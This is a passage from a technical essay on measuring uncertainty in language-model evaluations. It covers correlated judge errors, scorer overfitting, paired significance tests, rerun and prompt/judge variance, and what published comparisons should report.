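Ten judgments from five open models had an error correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judgments. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91–93% accurate on 400 pairs of responses, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, and their majority verdict was right 93.3% of the time, little better than one of them alone. Rotating judges doesn't solve this problem, because an error that the whole panel shares stays in the average.

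### What no scorer can recover

If ten judges each marked model A's 500 answers ten times, they could estimate the score for those answers precisely at 74%, but a new run of A might still score 72%. In the formula from CyclicJudge, extra judges and repeated judgments do not reduce $\sigma_\beta^2/n$, because the cache still holds one answer per item.

Rescoring can't recover the missing part of an answer that a length cap cut short. When Verma capped answers at 256 tokens, the cap cut off 59% of them and accuracy was 51.55%. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, accuracy was 93.18%.

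A complete answer may also lack the evidence that a judge needs. *AutoRefine* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) studied judges of code written by an agent. When the judge had no reference solution, a second model that was given the test results tried to explain each failure from the code. It could not explain 12 of 13 failures, because the code looked correct and only hidden tests exposed the fault. Two teams of engineers read a sample of 25 such failures without knowing the results, and one team missed 23 and the other 22. Rewording the judge's prompt would not have solved this problem, but running the tests on the stored code did.

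### Fitting a scorer to one cache

Rescoring takes so little work that researchers can keep adjusting a scorer until it works well on the stored text. Suppose someone reads the 130 multiple-choice answers from A that were marked wrong and finds six correct ones that the scorer missed because they ended with phrases such as "so I'd go with C". They add a rule that takes the last capital letter standing alone. It recovers all six and breaks nothing else in the cache. In the next run, A writes "B, because the patient lacks vitamin C", and the rule records C. No stored answer ended that way, so the cache didn't reveal the problem.

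Choosing the best of many judge prompts has the same effect, but nothing looks odd. Suppose 20 prompts each agree with human labels 80% of the time in the long run. On 100 labelled outputs, each prompt's measured agreement has a standard deviation of four percentage points. If the prompts make independent errors, the best of the 20 will score about 87% on average, but only about 80% on new outputs. If the prompts share errors, the best score would still be inflated, but by less.

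In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), researchers labelled 540 outputs by hand and adjusted a judging prompt until DeepSeek V4 Pro's verdicts matched the labels more closely. They then tested the prompt on 108 held-out labelled outputs. DeepSeek's agreement with the labels, corrected for chance, fell from 0.555 to 0.350. Kimi K3, which had not been used to adjust the prompt, scored 0.712 on the first set and 0.711 on the second. The researchers interpreted DeepSeek's drop as a sign of overfitting and chose Kimi as their main judge.

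The remedy is to test the scorer on outputs that nobody used to write or choose it. Shahidi and colleagues divided their stored code changes by task, using 127 to revise the judge's prompt, 85 to choose the best version and 85 for the final test. Dividing by task matters because two answers to the same task can share a peculiarity, which would give a scorer tuned on one an unfair advantage on the other. On the final set, agreement corrected for chance rose from 0.36 to 0.60, so the improvement was not just a fit to the training examples. If they had then revised the prompt to fix errors in the final set, they would have needed another set to test it.

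Testing a scorer on a held-out part of an old cache can't show how it will handle a different kind of output. Shahidi and colleagues also retuned a judge for an agent whose workflow had changed. On 17 held-out recent code changes, agreement rose from 0.16 with the old prompt to 0.51 with the new one. On 16 changes from the earlier workflow, the old prompt scored 0.50 and the new one −0.02. These samples are very small, but the reversal is what we would expect if each prompt suited the outputs used to develop it. If the scorer in the running example was tuned on A's answers, a fair comparison requires checking it against labelled answers from both A and B that were not used for tuning.

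## How can the missing variation be bounded?

The stored scores are enough for a valid significance test and put an upper limit on how much a rerun would change the result. To estimate the actual change, researchers need to generate new answers to a random sample of the items. To account for the choice of prompt and judge as well, they need to run a small experiment, scoring the same items with several judges and prompt wordings.

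### Testing a difference with the cache alone

Suppose a new model, E, answers the same 500 items as model A in the running example. Both models solve 315 items, A alone solves 55, E alone solves 70, and neither solves the other 60. E therefore leads A by three points, 77% to 74%.

Only the 125 items on which the models disagree show which one is better. If A alone solves $b$ items and E alone solves $c$, the gap and its paired standard error are

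$$\hat\delta = \frac{c-b}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(c-b)^2}{n}}$$

Here the standard error is $\sqrt{125-0.45}/500$, or about 2.2 points. Dividing the gap by the standard error gives a z-score of about 1.3, below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.4 to 7.4 points, so the cache doesn't establish either that E is better or that the two are equally good.

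An exact test leads to the same conclusion without assuming a bell curve. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. A fair coin tossed 125 times splits at least as unevenly as 70 to 55 about 21% of the time. Model A's five-point lead over B comes from a split of 70 to 45, and a fair coin tossed 115 times splits at least that unevenly only about 2.5% of the time.

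Quinn McNemar published the original form of this test in 1947. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, use an exact, one-sided version to check whether a faster or smaller version of a model has lost accuracy. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on 25,282 items, then again with part of its working memory stored in eight bits instead of 16. The eight-bit version failed 1,241 items that the original had solved and solved 1,042 that the original had failed. Accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points, but if items were equally likely to change in either direction, a gap this large in the original's favour would occur about once in 60,000 tries. When they reran the original model, 163 items got worse and 168 got better, which is consistent with chance.

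### The smallest difference a design can detect

A test can miss a real difference, so it helps to know in advance what size of difference it would usually catch. Miller gives a formula for this. For models A and E it is

$$\delta = (z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K_A+\sigma_E^2/K_E}{n}}$$

Here $\omega^2$ is the data variance of the difference between the models, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$ are their prediction variances, and $K_A$ and $K_E$ are the numbers of answers per item. For a test at the 5% level with 80% power, the two z-values are 1.96 and 0.84. With one answer per item, the expression above $n$ is the variance of the observed differences, which is close to the share of items on which the models disagree, so the formula can be evaluated from the cache alone.

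| Share of items on which the models disagree | 200 items | 500 items | 2,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.4 points | 2.8 points | 1.4 points |
| 10% | 6.3 points | 4.0 points | 2.0 points |
| 25% | 9.9 points | 6.3 points | 3.1 points |

A and E disagree on 25% of the items, so this test would reliably detect only differences of about 6.3 points or more. A smaller observed gap can still be significant, as A's five-point lead over B is, but the test would often miss a true gap of five points. Reliably detecting a three-point gap at this rate of disagreement would require about 2,200 items.

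The table covers one planned comparison. Ten models make 45 pairs, and about two would look significant at the 5% level even if all ten models were equally good. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such tests, reanalysed a public comparison of many models. After correcting for the number of comparisons, it found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant.

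### Small tests need other intervals

Bowyer and colleagues' warning about small tests applies to both the standard error and the table. In their simulations with 100 items, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and even less often with fewer items. Resampling the items did not help. Intervals for paired comparisons and for clustered questions were also too narrow.

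The failure is most obvious at the extremes. A model that answers all 20 questions correctly gets a standard error of zero, which would mean that its accuracy is certainly 100%. The Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, gives 84% to 100%. A Bayesian interval that initially treats every accuracy as equally likely gives almost the same range. For model A's 370 out of 500, the Wilson and ordinary intervals differ by only about 0.2 points, so there is no drawback to using the safer formula on a larger test.

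In a paired comparison, two models may disagree on only a few items even when the test isn't tiny. Suppose one model solves five of AIME's 30 problems that another model fails, and the reverse never happens. The ordinary formula gives a z-score of about 2.4 and a p-value below 0.02. But five flips of a fair coin all land the same way 6% of the time, so the difference isn't significant under the exact test. Bowyer and colleagues don't give a minimum number of items for using the ordinary formula safely, because it depends on the data.

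### Rerunning a random sample of items

The cached outputs also give an upper bound on how much of the three-point gap could come from randomness in the models' answers. The average squared difference between the two models' marks is 0.25, and prediction noise can account for at most all of it. If both models were rerun on the same 500 items, the gap would therefore vary with a standard deviation of at most about 2.2 points. That standard deviation could also be zero, if each model repeated its own answers on every run.

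New answers to part of the test can narrow that range. The researcher picks $m$ items at random, turns off the output cache, and has each model answer them $K$ times with the original settings. If a model gets a share $\hat p_i$ of its answers to item $i$ right, the estimate of its prediction variance is

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{K}{K-1}\,\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)$$

Dividing this by the full number of items and taking the square root gives the standard deviation of the whole score between runs.

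Suppose models A and E each answer 100 of the 500 items five more times, which takes 1,000 new answers, as many as the two models gave originally. A gets the same mark all five times on 60 items. On 22 items one mark differs from the other four, and on 18 the marks split three to two. The variances for these three patterns are 0, 0.2 and 0.3, so A's prediction variance, averaged over the 100 items, is 0.098. A's score on all 500 items would therefore vary between reruns with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.098/500}$, or 1.4 points. Because this estimate comes from a sample of items, the true value could differ, but it is probably between 1.2 and 1.6 points.

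If E's prediction variance is 0.090, the two prediction variances add up to 0.188. The observed differences had a variance of 0.249, which leaves 0.061 for data noise. The standard error of 2.2 points then splits into 1.9 from the draw of answers and 1.1 from the choice of items (1.9² + 1.1² ≈ 2.2²). The 1.1 is much less certain because it comes from a subtraction, and anything from about 0.5 to 1.5 points would fit the data.

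Rerunning A once on all 500 items costs the same as getting five new answers to each of 100 items, and it can give a better estimate of the prediction variance. If the model and its settings haven't changed, each item then has a cached answer and a new one, and the estimate is half the share of items whose mark changes. If 98 of the 500 marks changed, the estimate would again be 0.098, with about a quarter less error than the smaller sample would give. If the provider may have updated the model since the first run, several new answers to a smaller sample are safer, because they don't mix two versions.

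When a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter and no reasoning, no reruns are needed if the probability of the right letter is available. Miller recommends using that probability as the item's score, which removes all prediction noise.

If the items come in groups, such as several questions about one passage, Miller advises sampling whole groups. Otherwise, the sample can't show how strongly the answers within a group are correlated.

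### A targeted check on seeds

A check on a small part of a study can rule out the worst case without fully measuring the variation. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) set parts of small language models to zero and looked through 112,426 outputs for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language that can follow brain damage. When they damaged only part of a component, they chose the weights to remove at random, and the main study made one such draw per condition. The seed therefore changes the model itself, but not how tokens are chosen, because the models always produced the most likely token.

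One experiment removed a random 75% of the weights from one component of a model at a time, and repeated the draw with three seeds in two layers, which gave 480 answers. With the same seed, the symptom profiles for damage to an attention component and damage to a feed-forward component were 0.173 apart on average, compared with 0.135 for the same component with different seeds. In a larger check of 1,600 answers that measured only surface features such as length and repetition, the two distances were nearly equal, at 2.51 and 2.42.

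The contrast between components didn't come from one unusual draw, but changing the seed altered the profiles almost as much as changing the component. Roll and colleagues describe the exercise as a targeted check, not an average over all possible draws. They scored symptoms only in layers where the main results had already shown a visible difference, so the figures can't be generalized to the full study the way figures from a random sample could.

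The study's stronger safeguard was to remove a component completely, which involves no random draws and so needs no seed. In that condition, the contrast between attention and feed-forward components was about twice as large as in the study overall.

### Reruns are not new items

Counting repeated answers as separate items shrinks the standard error and can make a chance difference look significant. Kübler and colleagues show this by imagining identical reruns. Suppose models A and E run at temperature zero on deterministic software and answer the 500 items five times. Every run gives the same split of 55 to 70. Pooling the runs gives 275 to 350, and the p-value falls from 0.21 to about 0.003, although the last four runs added no information. Enough identical reruns would bring the p-value arbitrarily close to zero.

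The remedy is to average each model's repeats into one success rate per item, then subtract one model's rate from the other's. If the models are equally good, swapping their labels on any item should make no systematic difference. Software therefore flips the sign of each of the 500 differences at random, averages them, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of these shuffled averages that are at least as large as the real one, with one added to both the number of such averages and the total number of shuffles so that it can never be exactly zero. Identical reruns don't change the p-value because they leave each item's success rates unchanged.

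Kübler and colleagues tried this on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which answered each question in two tests 24 times. An ordinary rerun scored half a point higher, and the method correctly detected no loss of accuracy. When they cut the model's maximum context from 128,000 to 32,000 tokens, the average fell by seven points and the p-value was the lowest possible with 100,000 shuffles.

Pooling can also make an interval too wide. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems under each of two prompts. The pooled interval was typically twice the correct width for a claim about the average over many runs on these 99 problems, because it included lasting differences in difficulty between problems as if they were chance variation. For a claim about new problems, it was typically half the correct width.

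### Varying prompts and judges as well

Reruns under one prompt and one judge don't show how scores would change with another prompt or judge. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) offers a framework called Total Evaluation Error that estimates all these sources of variation together. It treats each score as the overall average plus separate effects for the item, the prompt wording, the temperature and the model, which may be the judge or the model being tested. It also adds effects for particular pairs of these factors, since a judge may be unusually harsh on one item, and a term for whatever changes when the same call is repeated.

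A pilot study runs combinations of these choices and estimates how much variance each effect contributes. The researcher can then project the variance of the average score for a design that nobody has run yet. With $N$ items, $V$ prompt wordings, $M$ judges and $R$ repeats, the main terms are

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar s) \approx \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{V}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{M}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item × judge}}}{NM}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt × judge}}}{VM}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}}{NVMR}$$

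The full formula has four more terms for other combinations and leftover error. The prompt and judge terms are errors that a whole run shares, so the usual standard error does not include them. In Messing's applications to safety and political ideology, that standard error was 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected one.

More data can make a confidence interval less reliable when it all comes from one judge and one prompt. In Messing's simulated comparisons between chatbots, one judge with one prompt stood in for a panel of three judges and five prompts. The usual 95% interval did reasonably well with 100 comparisons. With 2,000, it contained the panel's average only 78% of the time, because it had narrowed around the result from a single judge and prompt.

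The safety application used 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a test of whether models give harmful answers. Three judges scored every response under several wordings of the instructions. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and differences between judges that were specific to particular items accounted for another 16.7%. Differences between items within a category of harm contributed 20.8%, and the wording of the instructions by itself contributed less than 0.5%.

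These shares show which additions are worth paying for. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would lower the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats would lower it by only a further 5%, at 120 times the cost of the one-prompt, one-judge design.

All of this variation comes from scoring. Messing treats each stored response as an item, so the tested models generated no new responses, and anyone with cached responses and two more judges can get the 49% improvement. But with one response per prompt, the analysis can't separate a model's run-to-run variation from the differences between items.

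The advice is different for MMLU, a multiple-choice test that has an answer key and so needs no judge. Questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and prompt wording for under 3%. Messing compared ways of spending a fixed number of calls on a pool of 200 questions. Asking each question three times under the same prompt produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using new questions first and then new prompt wordings once the questions ran out.

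The result depends on which prompts count as versions of the same test. Messing left out a fifth prompt, which didn't tell the model to reply with a letter, because many of the model's answers to it were cut off before they reached a choice. Including it and counting those answers as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance from under 3% to 70%. A researcher therefore has to decide which prompts are acceptable before seeing how much they change the score.

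Error bars based on reruns alone can leave out most of the uncertainty. The published intervals for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks for agents, reflect only repeated attempts at the same tasks. They separate four of 16 neighbouring pairs of models. When Messing added the variation between tasks and between the agents' scaffolds, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

### How much more runs can achieve

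Since reruns don't reduce data noise, their benefit has a limit. Zhou and colleagues express it as the largest factor by which reruns can reduce the variance of a score:

$$\frac{\text{variance with one run}}{\text{variance with unlimited runs}} = 1+\frac{\text{prediction variance}}{\text{data variance}}$$

On their programming problems, the median across models was 1.34. Unlimited reruns would therefore narrow a typical model's confidence interval by only 14%, and the largest reduction for any model was 23%. Models got the same result, pass or fail, in all five runs on about 80% of the problems, so averaging had little variation to reduce. Even with five runs per problem, 12 of the 15 gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant.

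In Wang's comparison of two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, the z-score was 1.7 with one prediction per task. Averaging over five consecutive saved versions of each model raised it to 3.5.

Part of the explanation is that Zhou and colleagues calculated the limit for one model's score, while Wang compared models item by item. Item-by-item comparison leaves much less data noise, so reruns can narrow the interval more. If two typical models from the programming study had success rates with a correlation of 0.8, the limit for the difference between them would be 2.7 instead of 1.34, and reruns could narrow its interval by up to 39%. In the running example, the limit is about 2 for A's score and about 4 for the gap between A and E.

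The limit also depends on the setting. Zhou and colleagues ran most of their models at temperature 0.3, where answers vary less than at the higher temperatures common in other studies, and their problems tended to be either easy or hard for a given model. They present the limit as a measurement of one test and say others should repeat the measurement on their own tests. Two or three runs on half the problems were enough to estimate the limit with a typical error of about 0.2 to 0.3.

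For models A and E, five runs instead of one would cut the standard error for new items from 2.2 points to 1.4. If the gap stayed at three points, it would then be significant. Even with unlimited runs, the standard error would not fall below 1.1 points, which is still too large to give an 80% chance of detecting a true three-point difference.

### Choosing between items, runs, prompts and judges

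Once a pilot has estimated the variance from each source, extra money should go to whatever removes the most variance per dollar. Suppose a judge scores one answer to each of 200 items. In squared points, the pilot estimates are 3 for the choice of items, 1 for the draw of answers, 1 for the prompt wording and 9 for the judge. The total of 14 gives a standard error of 3.7 points.

| Addition | Remaining variance | Standard error | New answers needed |
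|---|---|---|---|
| Second run with the same prompt | 13.5 | 3.7 points | 200 |
| Second run with a different wording | 13.0 | 3.6 points | 200 |
| 200 more items | 12.0 | 3.5 points | 200 |
| Second judge for the stored answers | 9.5 | 3.1 points | None |

Adding a second judge is by far the best option here, and it also costs the least because it uses the cached outputs. If the evaluation used an answer key instead of a judge, the best option would be adding the 200 new items. A run with a new prompt wording is more useful than a repeat of the old one because it averages out two kinds of variation at once. But if the claim concerns one exact prompt, such as the one in a finished product, only runs with that prompt are useful.

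New items are not always available at the price of an answer, because someone has to write and check them. If an item costs $c_p$ and an answer costs $c_g$, Zhou and colleagues show that the best number of runs is

$$R^{*} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{prediction variance}}{\text{data variance}}\cdot\frac{c_p}{c_g}}$$

On their test, repeated runs become worthwhile once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as an answer, and five runs are ideal when it costs nearly 90 times as much. The best number of runs is higher for a paired comparison. In the running example, if a new item cost as much as ten answers, the best number by the same reasoning would be about four runs of each model. Precision changes little near the best number, so a rough estimate is enough.

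Adding test items also reduces uncertainty less when the items resemble each other. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which one template produces many variants with different names and numbers. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the score's standard deviation was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates with ten variants each. The usual confidence interval was equally wide in both cases, and in the second it contained the true score only about half the time.

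The textbook correction multiplies the variance by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of items from each source and $\rho$ is the correlation between those items. With ten variants per template and Qiu's estimate of 0.74 for $\rho$, the factor is 7.7, so 100 problems carry about as much information as 13 unrelated ones.

A test with very few sources can't reveal this problem from its own results. Qiu drew 40 tasks from a single software repository in SWE-bench Verified and resampled whole repositories to build an interval. With only one repository there was nothing to resample, and the interval never contained the true score. But public results from ten earlier systems predicted, to within 3% for a typical new system, how much precision it would lose when its tasks came from two, four or eight repositories. Someone with a single cached run can correct for this loss in the same way, without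 generating new answers.

Evaluators can also divide judge calls unevenly. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) finds that, for a fixed total of calls, using more items reduces the variance between items, but part of the noise from the calls stays the same however they are divided. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) proposes making more calls for answers where the judge's scores vary more.

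Suppose a judge always gives the same mark to 80 of 100 answers and chooses between two marks at random, with equal probability, for the other 20. Calling the judge three times per answer takes 300 calls. Calling it once for each of the 80 and 11 times for each of the 20 also takes 300 calls, but leaves less than a third as much variance from the judge's randomness. The researcher doesn't know in advance which answers will get inconsistent marks, so methods of this kind adjust the allocation as scores come in. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) extends the idea to judges that differ in price and reliability, since a small specialised judge may do better than an expensive general one on some subjects.

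Developers who repeatedly compare versions of one model can save money by dropping questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times on MMLU-Pro and found that 5,604 of the 12,032 questions fit this description. Removing such questions almost halved the test but kept 86% to 89% of the questions on which two compressed versions of the model differed from the original. The shorter test is good for detecting a change in the model but no longer measures accuracy on MMLU-Pro.

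### Errors that stay the same in every run

Some errors don't vary between runs, so repeating the runs can't expose or reduce them. If an answer key wrongly marks ten of 500 correct answers as mistakes, the score will be two points too low every time. Adding judges doesn't help with a mistake they all make. In the programming study, a faulty program that passes the hidden tests counts as a success every time the model writes it.

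Gaps in a test's subject matter are another source of fixed error. Messing gives the example of a toxicity test that leaves out coded hate speech. Such a test would precisely estimate only part of the problem. Adding similar items would make the estimate more precise, but correcting it would require items with coded hate speech. Similarly, if a model saw the questions during training, reruns will reproduce its inflated score. Zhou and colleagues chose recent problems to reduce this risk but did not test for it.

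Finding these errors takes evidence from outside the runs. To test the answer key or the judge, a person can check a random sample of the marks by hand. Even if 100 checked marks contain no error, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3%, which is as large as E's lead over A.

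## How should a published comparison describe these limits?

A published comparison should state which quantity the score estimates and which kinds of variation the error bars cover, and its claims should be worded to match. This takes a few sentences and often requires no new model runs. Official guidance and conference checklists now call for much of this information, but public records of test results usually lack even the sampling temperature.

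### One score, two error bars

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-3, names the two estimands that readers most often confuse. "Benchmark accuracy" is accuracy on a fixed set of questions, while "generalized accuracy" is accuracy on all potential questions similar to those in the set.

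With $n$ items and $K$ answers to each, the standard errors are

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{benchmark}} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{prediction variance}}{nK}}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}_{\text{generalized}} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{data variance}+\text{prediction variance}/K}{n}}$$

The partial rerun in the previous section put model A's prediction variance at 0.098. A's 74% on 500 items therefore has two different intervals.

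| | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How often does A get these 500 items right? | How often does A get items like these right? |
| Estimate | 74% | 74% |
| Standard error | 1.4 points | 2.0 points |
| 95% confidence interval | 71.3% to 76.7% | 70.2% to 77.8% |
| Can the cache alone supply this interval? | No | Yes |

The usual formula divides the standard deviation of the marks by $\sqrt{n}$, which gives the 2.0 points. NIST's *New Report* explains that this method is valid for generalized accuracy but makes the interval for benchmark accuracy too wide. A team with one answer per item can still quote that interval if it says the true uncertainty is probably smaller.

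The choice of estimand can also decide whether a difference is significant. Suppose models A and E from the previous section each answered every item five times, and E led by 2.5 points. With the variances estimated there, the standard error of the gap would be 0.9 points for these 500 items and 1.4 points for the wider population. E's lead would then be significant for these items but not for the wider population. NIST notes that this may happen with some real pairs of models.

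Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks and recommend a statistical model that estimates both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each language model. It gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but needs more assumptions. It also separates data variance (differences between questions) from prediction variance (differences between answers to the same question). The language models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on a task of judging whether arguments are logically valid, but the table problems had lower prediction variance and higher data variance.

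### Matching the claim to the evidence

The claims below run from weakest to strongest. The table applies only if the stored answers came from the model, prompt and setting that the claim is about. Otherwise, the cache directly supports only the first claim.

| Claim | What one cached answer per item supplies | What else the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| These outputs received this score | Everything | Nothing, though releasing the outputs and scorer lets others check it |
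| This configuration averages about 74% on items like these | An estimate and a valid interval, if the items resemble a random sample | Repeated answers, if the claim is about these 500 items only and needs an exact interval |
| Model A beats model B | A paired test under one prompt and one scorer | Other reasonable prompts, and more judges if a judge did the scoring |
| The model tends to do this | An average rate for this kind of item, but not the rate for any single item | Several answers per item, in the range of prompts or conversations that the claim covers |
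| The model never does this | An upper limit on the average rate, about 0.6% if none of 500 outputs shows the behaviour | No finite test can prove it, but more answers per prompt and more prompts lower the limit |
| The training method causes this | A comparison of one model from each method | Several models trained with each method, with everything else the same |

Small changes in wording can move a claim several rows down the table. "A answered 74% of the items correctly" describes the stored outputs, while "A answers 74% of such questions correctly" is a claim about new questions. "A refuses to explain how to make poisons" sounds like a description of the outputs, but most people will take it to mean that A always refuses. A safer version is "A refused all 500 requests, with one answer per request, which is consistent with an average failure rate of up to about 0.6% on similar requests".

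Repeated runs alone can't support a causal claim. If A and B come from different companies, they probably differ in size, training data and much else besides the training method. Running each model 100 times would measure the gap between them more precisely but wouldn't show which of these differences caused it.

### What to report

A reader who wants to check or repeat a comparison needs the following:

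- the exact model version and the provider that served it, such as gpt-4o-2024-05-13 rather than "GPT-4o"
- the full prompts for generating and for scoring the answers, including any system prompt, and how many other prompts the team tried first
- the temperature, top-p, reasoning effort and length limit, including any that the team left at their defaults
- the dates on which the models produced the answers
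- which seed the team fixed (training, answer sampling or item generation), or that the provider doesn't accept one
- the number of answers per item, and whether the model generated each one afresh
- the number of missing, cut-off or unreadable outputs from each model, and how the scorer treated them
- what the interval covers, how the team calculated it, and whether "±" means a standard deviation, a standard error or a confidence interval
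- the output and mark for every item, with the scoring code

The last entry matters because readers can't do a paired comparison from the averages alone.

Reporting the seed may not be enough to identify the test items. In *Corrective Diffusion Language Models*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested models on repairing computer programs in which a generator had planted errors. They ran the generator separately for each model with the same seed, but it produced different errors because it was written in Python, which can order the members of a set differently each time a program starts. When the error was a swapped name, only 26.7% of the faulty programs were identical for the two main models. Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 6,204 programs that matched, reached the same conclusion, and released the files so that others could use the same items.

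Unreported defaults can also affect results. In the same study, two versions of a model trained for 2,000 steps with the same objective, so reporting only the number of steps would not have distinguished them. For one version, the researchers had left the maximum number of steps unset. The software defaulted to a schedule of about 20 million steps, and training stopped while the learning rate was still rising. With at least two rounds of revision, that version repaired 5 to 7 percentage points more programs than the version with a planned length of 2,000 steps.

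### What official guidance and checklists require

Some official advice comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. Its *Best Practice* (2026) tells evaluators to run several trials per item and report standard errors or intervals. It also says to record the model version, provider, code version and all settings, and to keep complete logs from both the tested model and any judge. It warns that outputs can vary even at temperature zero.

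However, the document covers neither the interpretation of results nor tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It therefore offers little help with claims that a model "tends to" or "never" does something, which are the claims a single stored answer supports least. For more detail, it often refers readers to a NIST draft, AI 800-2, which has a part on analysing and reporting results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026 and describes the draft's practices as voluntary.

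Conferences have more direct influence over what researchers publish. Authors at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, complete a checklist that appears with the paper. In *standard error of what now*, Recht (2025) traces how the checklist's question about error bars grew. In 2023, authors were asked whether they had reported error bars, for example across random seeds, or other information about statistical significance. From 2024, they were also asked which sources of variation the error bars capture. Under the version printed in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), authors should explain how they calculated the error bars, state their assumptions and say whether each bar is a standard deviation or a standard error. Recht calls the question's growth "statistics creep", but agrees that checking whether a randomised method gives stable results is good.

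The kind of error bar matters a lot when there are few runs. If three runs have a standard deviation of one point, the standard error of their average is 0.6 points, and the 95% confidence interval extends 2.5 points either way. An author could print ±1.0, ±0.6 or ±2.5 after the same average.

Papers vary widely in how carefully they explain their error bars and ± values. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) states that every ± value is a standard deviation across seeds, not a standard error. It gives the number of seeds for every condition and labels the results of a two-seed experiment as descriptive. It also specifies its formula for the standard deviation, which matters because the two common formulas differ by about a fifth with three seeds. In contrast, *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) states that error bars appear "where they would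 make sense" and not where they would clutter the plots. A reader can't tell from that statement alone what the bars measure.

The checklist encourages disclosure but doesn't require authors to repeat experiments. NeurIPS's *Evaluations & Datasets 2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026) tell reviewers that answering "no" to some questions typically isn't a reason to reject a paper, and that authors should generally benefit from being open about limitations. Reviewers must also consider what each paper claims its evaluation shows. Authors must release code if their main contribution is reusable software. The guidelines strongly encourage releasing code for a new benchmark, and authors who don't must justify withholding it.

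### How often the information is missing

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They checked 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure for a minimal set of details needed to repeat the test, which for ordinary tests is only the temperature and the maximum output length. At least one required detail was missing in 96.5% of the combinations. The temperature was missing in 93.9% and the maximum length in 95.6%.

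In 180 cases where a developer and an independent group both tested the same model on the same benchmark, the developers' records contained none of these details, while the independent groups' records contained 16.6% of them.

These figures describe public records and don't directly measure how well papers follow a checklist. Reuel and colleagues drew on leaderboards, evaluation software and community contributions, so a setting that appears only in a paper's appendix could count as missing. But their minimal set doesn't include the seed, the hardware or the number of runs, so a record could pass their check and still leave out much of the list above.

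Differences between published scores are hard to explain when the settings are missing. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than 5%. That threshold doesn't account for chance, so some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs. Others may come from different prompts or length limits, but readers can't tell which without the settings.

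### Two disclosures from real papers

In their study of prompting methods, Aali and colleagues used single runs with a fixed seed at temperature zero. They state in the limitations section that their intervals account for the choice of test questions, but not for how the search for a better prompt might have turned out with another seed or data split.

MIPROv2, one of the methods the study tested, searches for instructions and worked examples to include in a prompt. On the question set MMLU-Pro, the prompt it found for Llama 3.3 scored 56.5%, with a margin of error of 3.1 points, compared with 64.7% for the plain prompt. That margin applies to one prompt from one search, so the result doesn't show that MIPROv2 generally makes Llama worse. The search used only 35 questions to choose among candidate prompts. A score on 35 questions has a standard error of about eight points, so another search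 could easily have picked a different prompt.

The disclosure's one weak point is that Aali and colleagues call their runs "deterministic" because the temperature was zero. Models behind an API can give different answers to the same prompt even at that setting, so "single runs at temperature zero" would have been accurate.

Zhang and colleagues went further and measured some of the variation that a single seed misses. They compared two methods of training diffusion language models, which fill in and revise many positions in a text instead of writing from left to right. One method was standard, and the other also teaches the model to recognise wrong tokens. They trained one small model with each method, then repeated both training runs with two more seeds.

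To make sure nothing else changed, they tested all six models with one frozen copy of the evaluation code. They verified the copy with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file's contents change. Every model received the same 3,213 faulty programs. After one round of revision, the new method's models had repaired 18.9% of them on average, compared with 13.9% for the standard method. The standard deviation across training seeds was 0.6 points for the new method and 0.03 for the standard one, and the worst model from the new method beat the best from the standard one.

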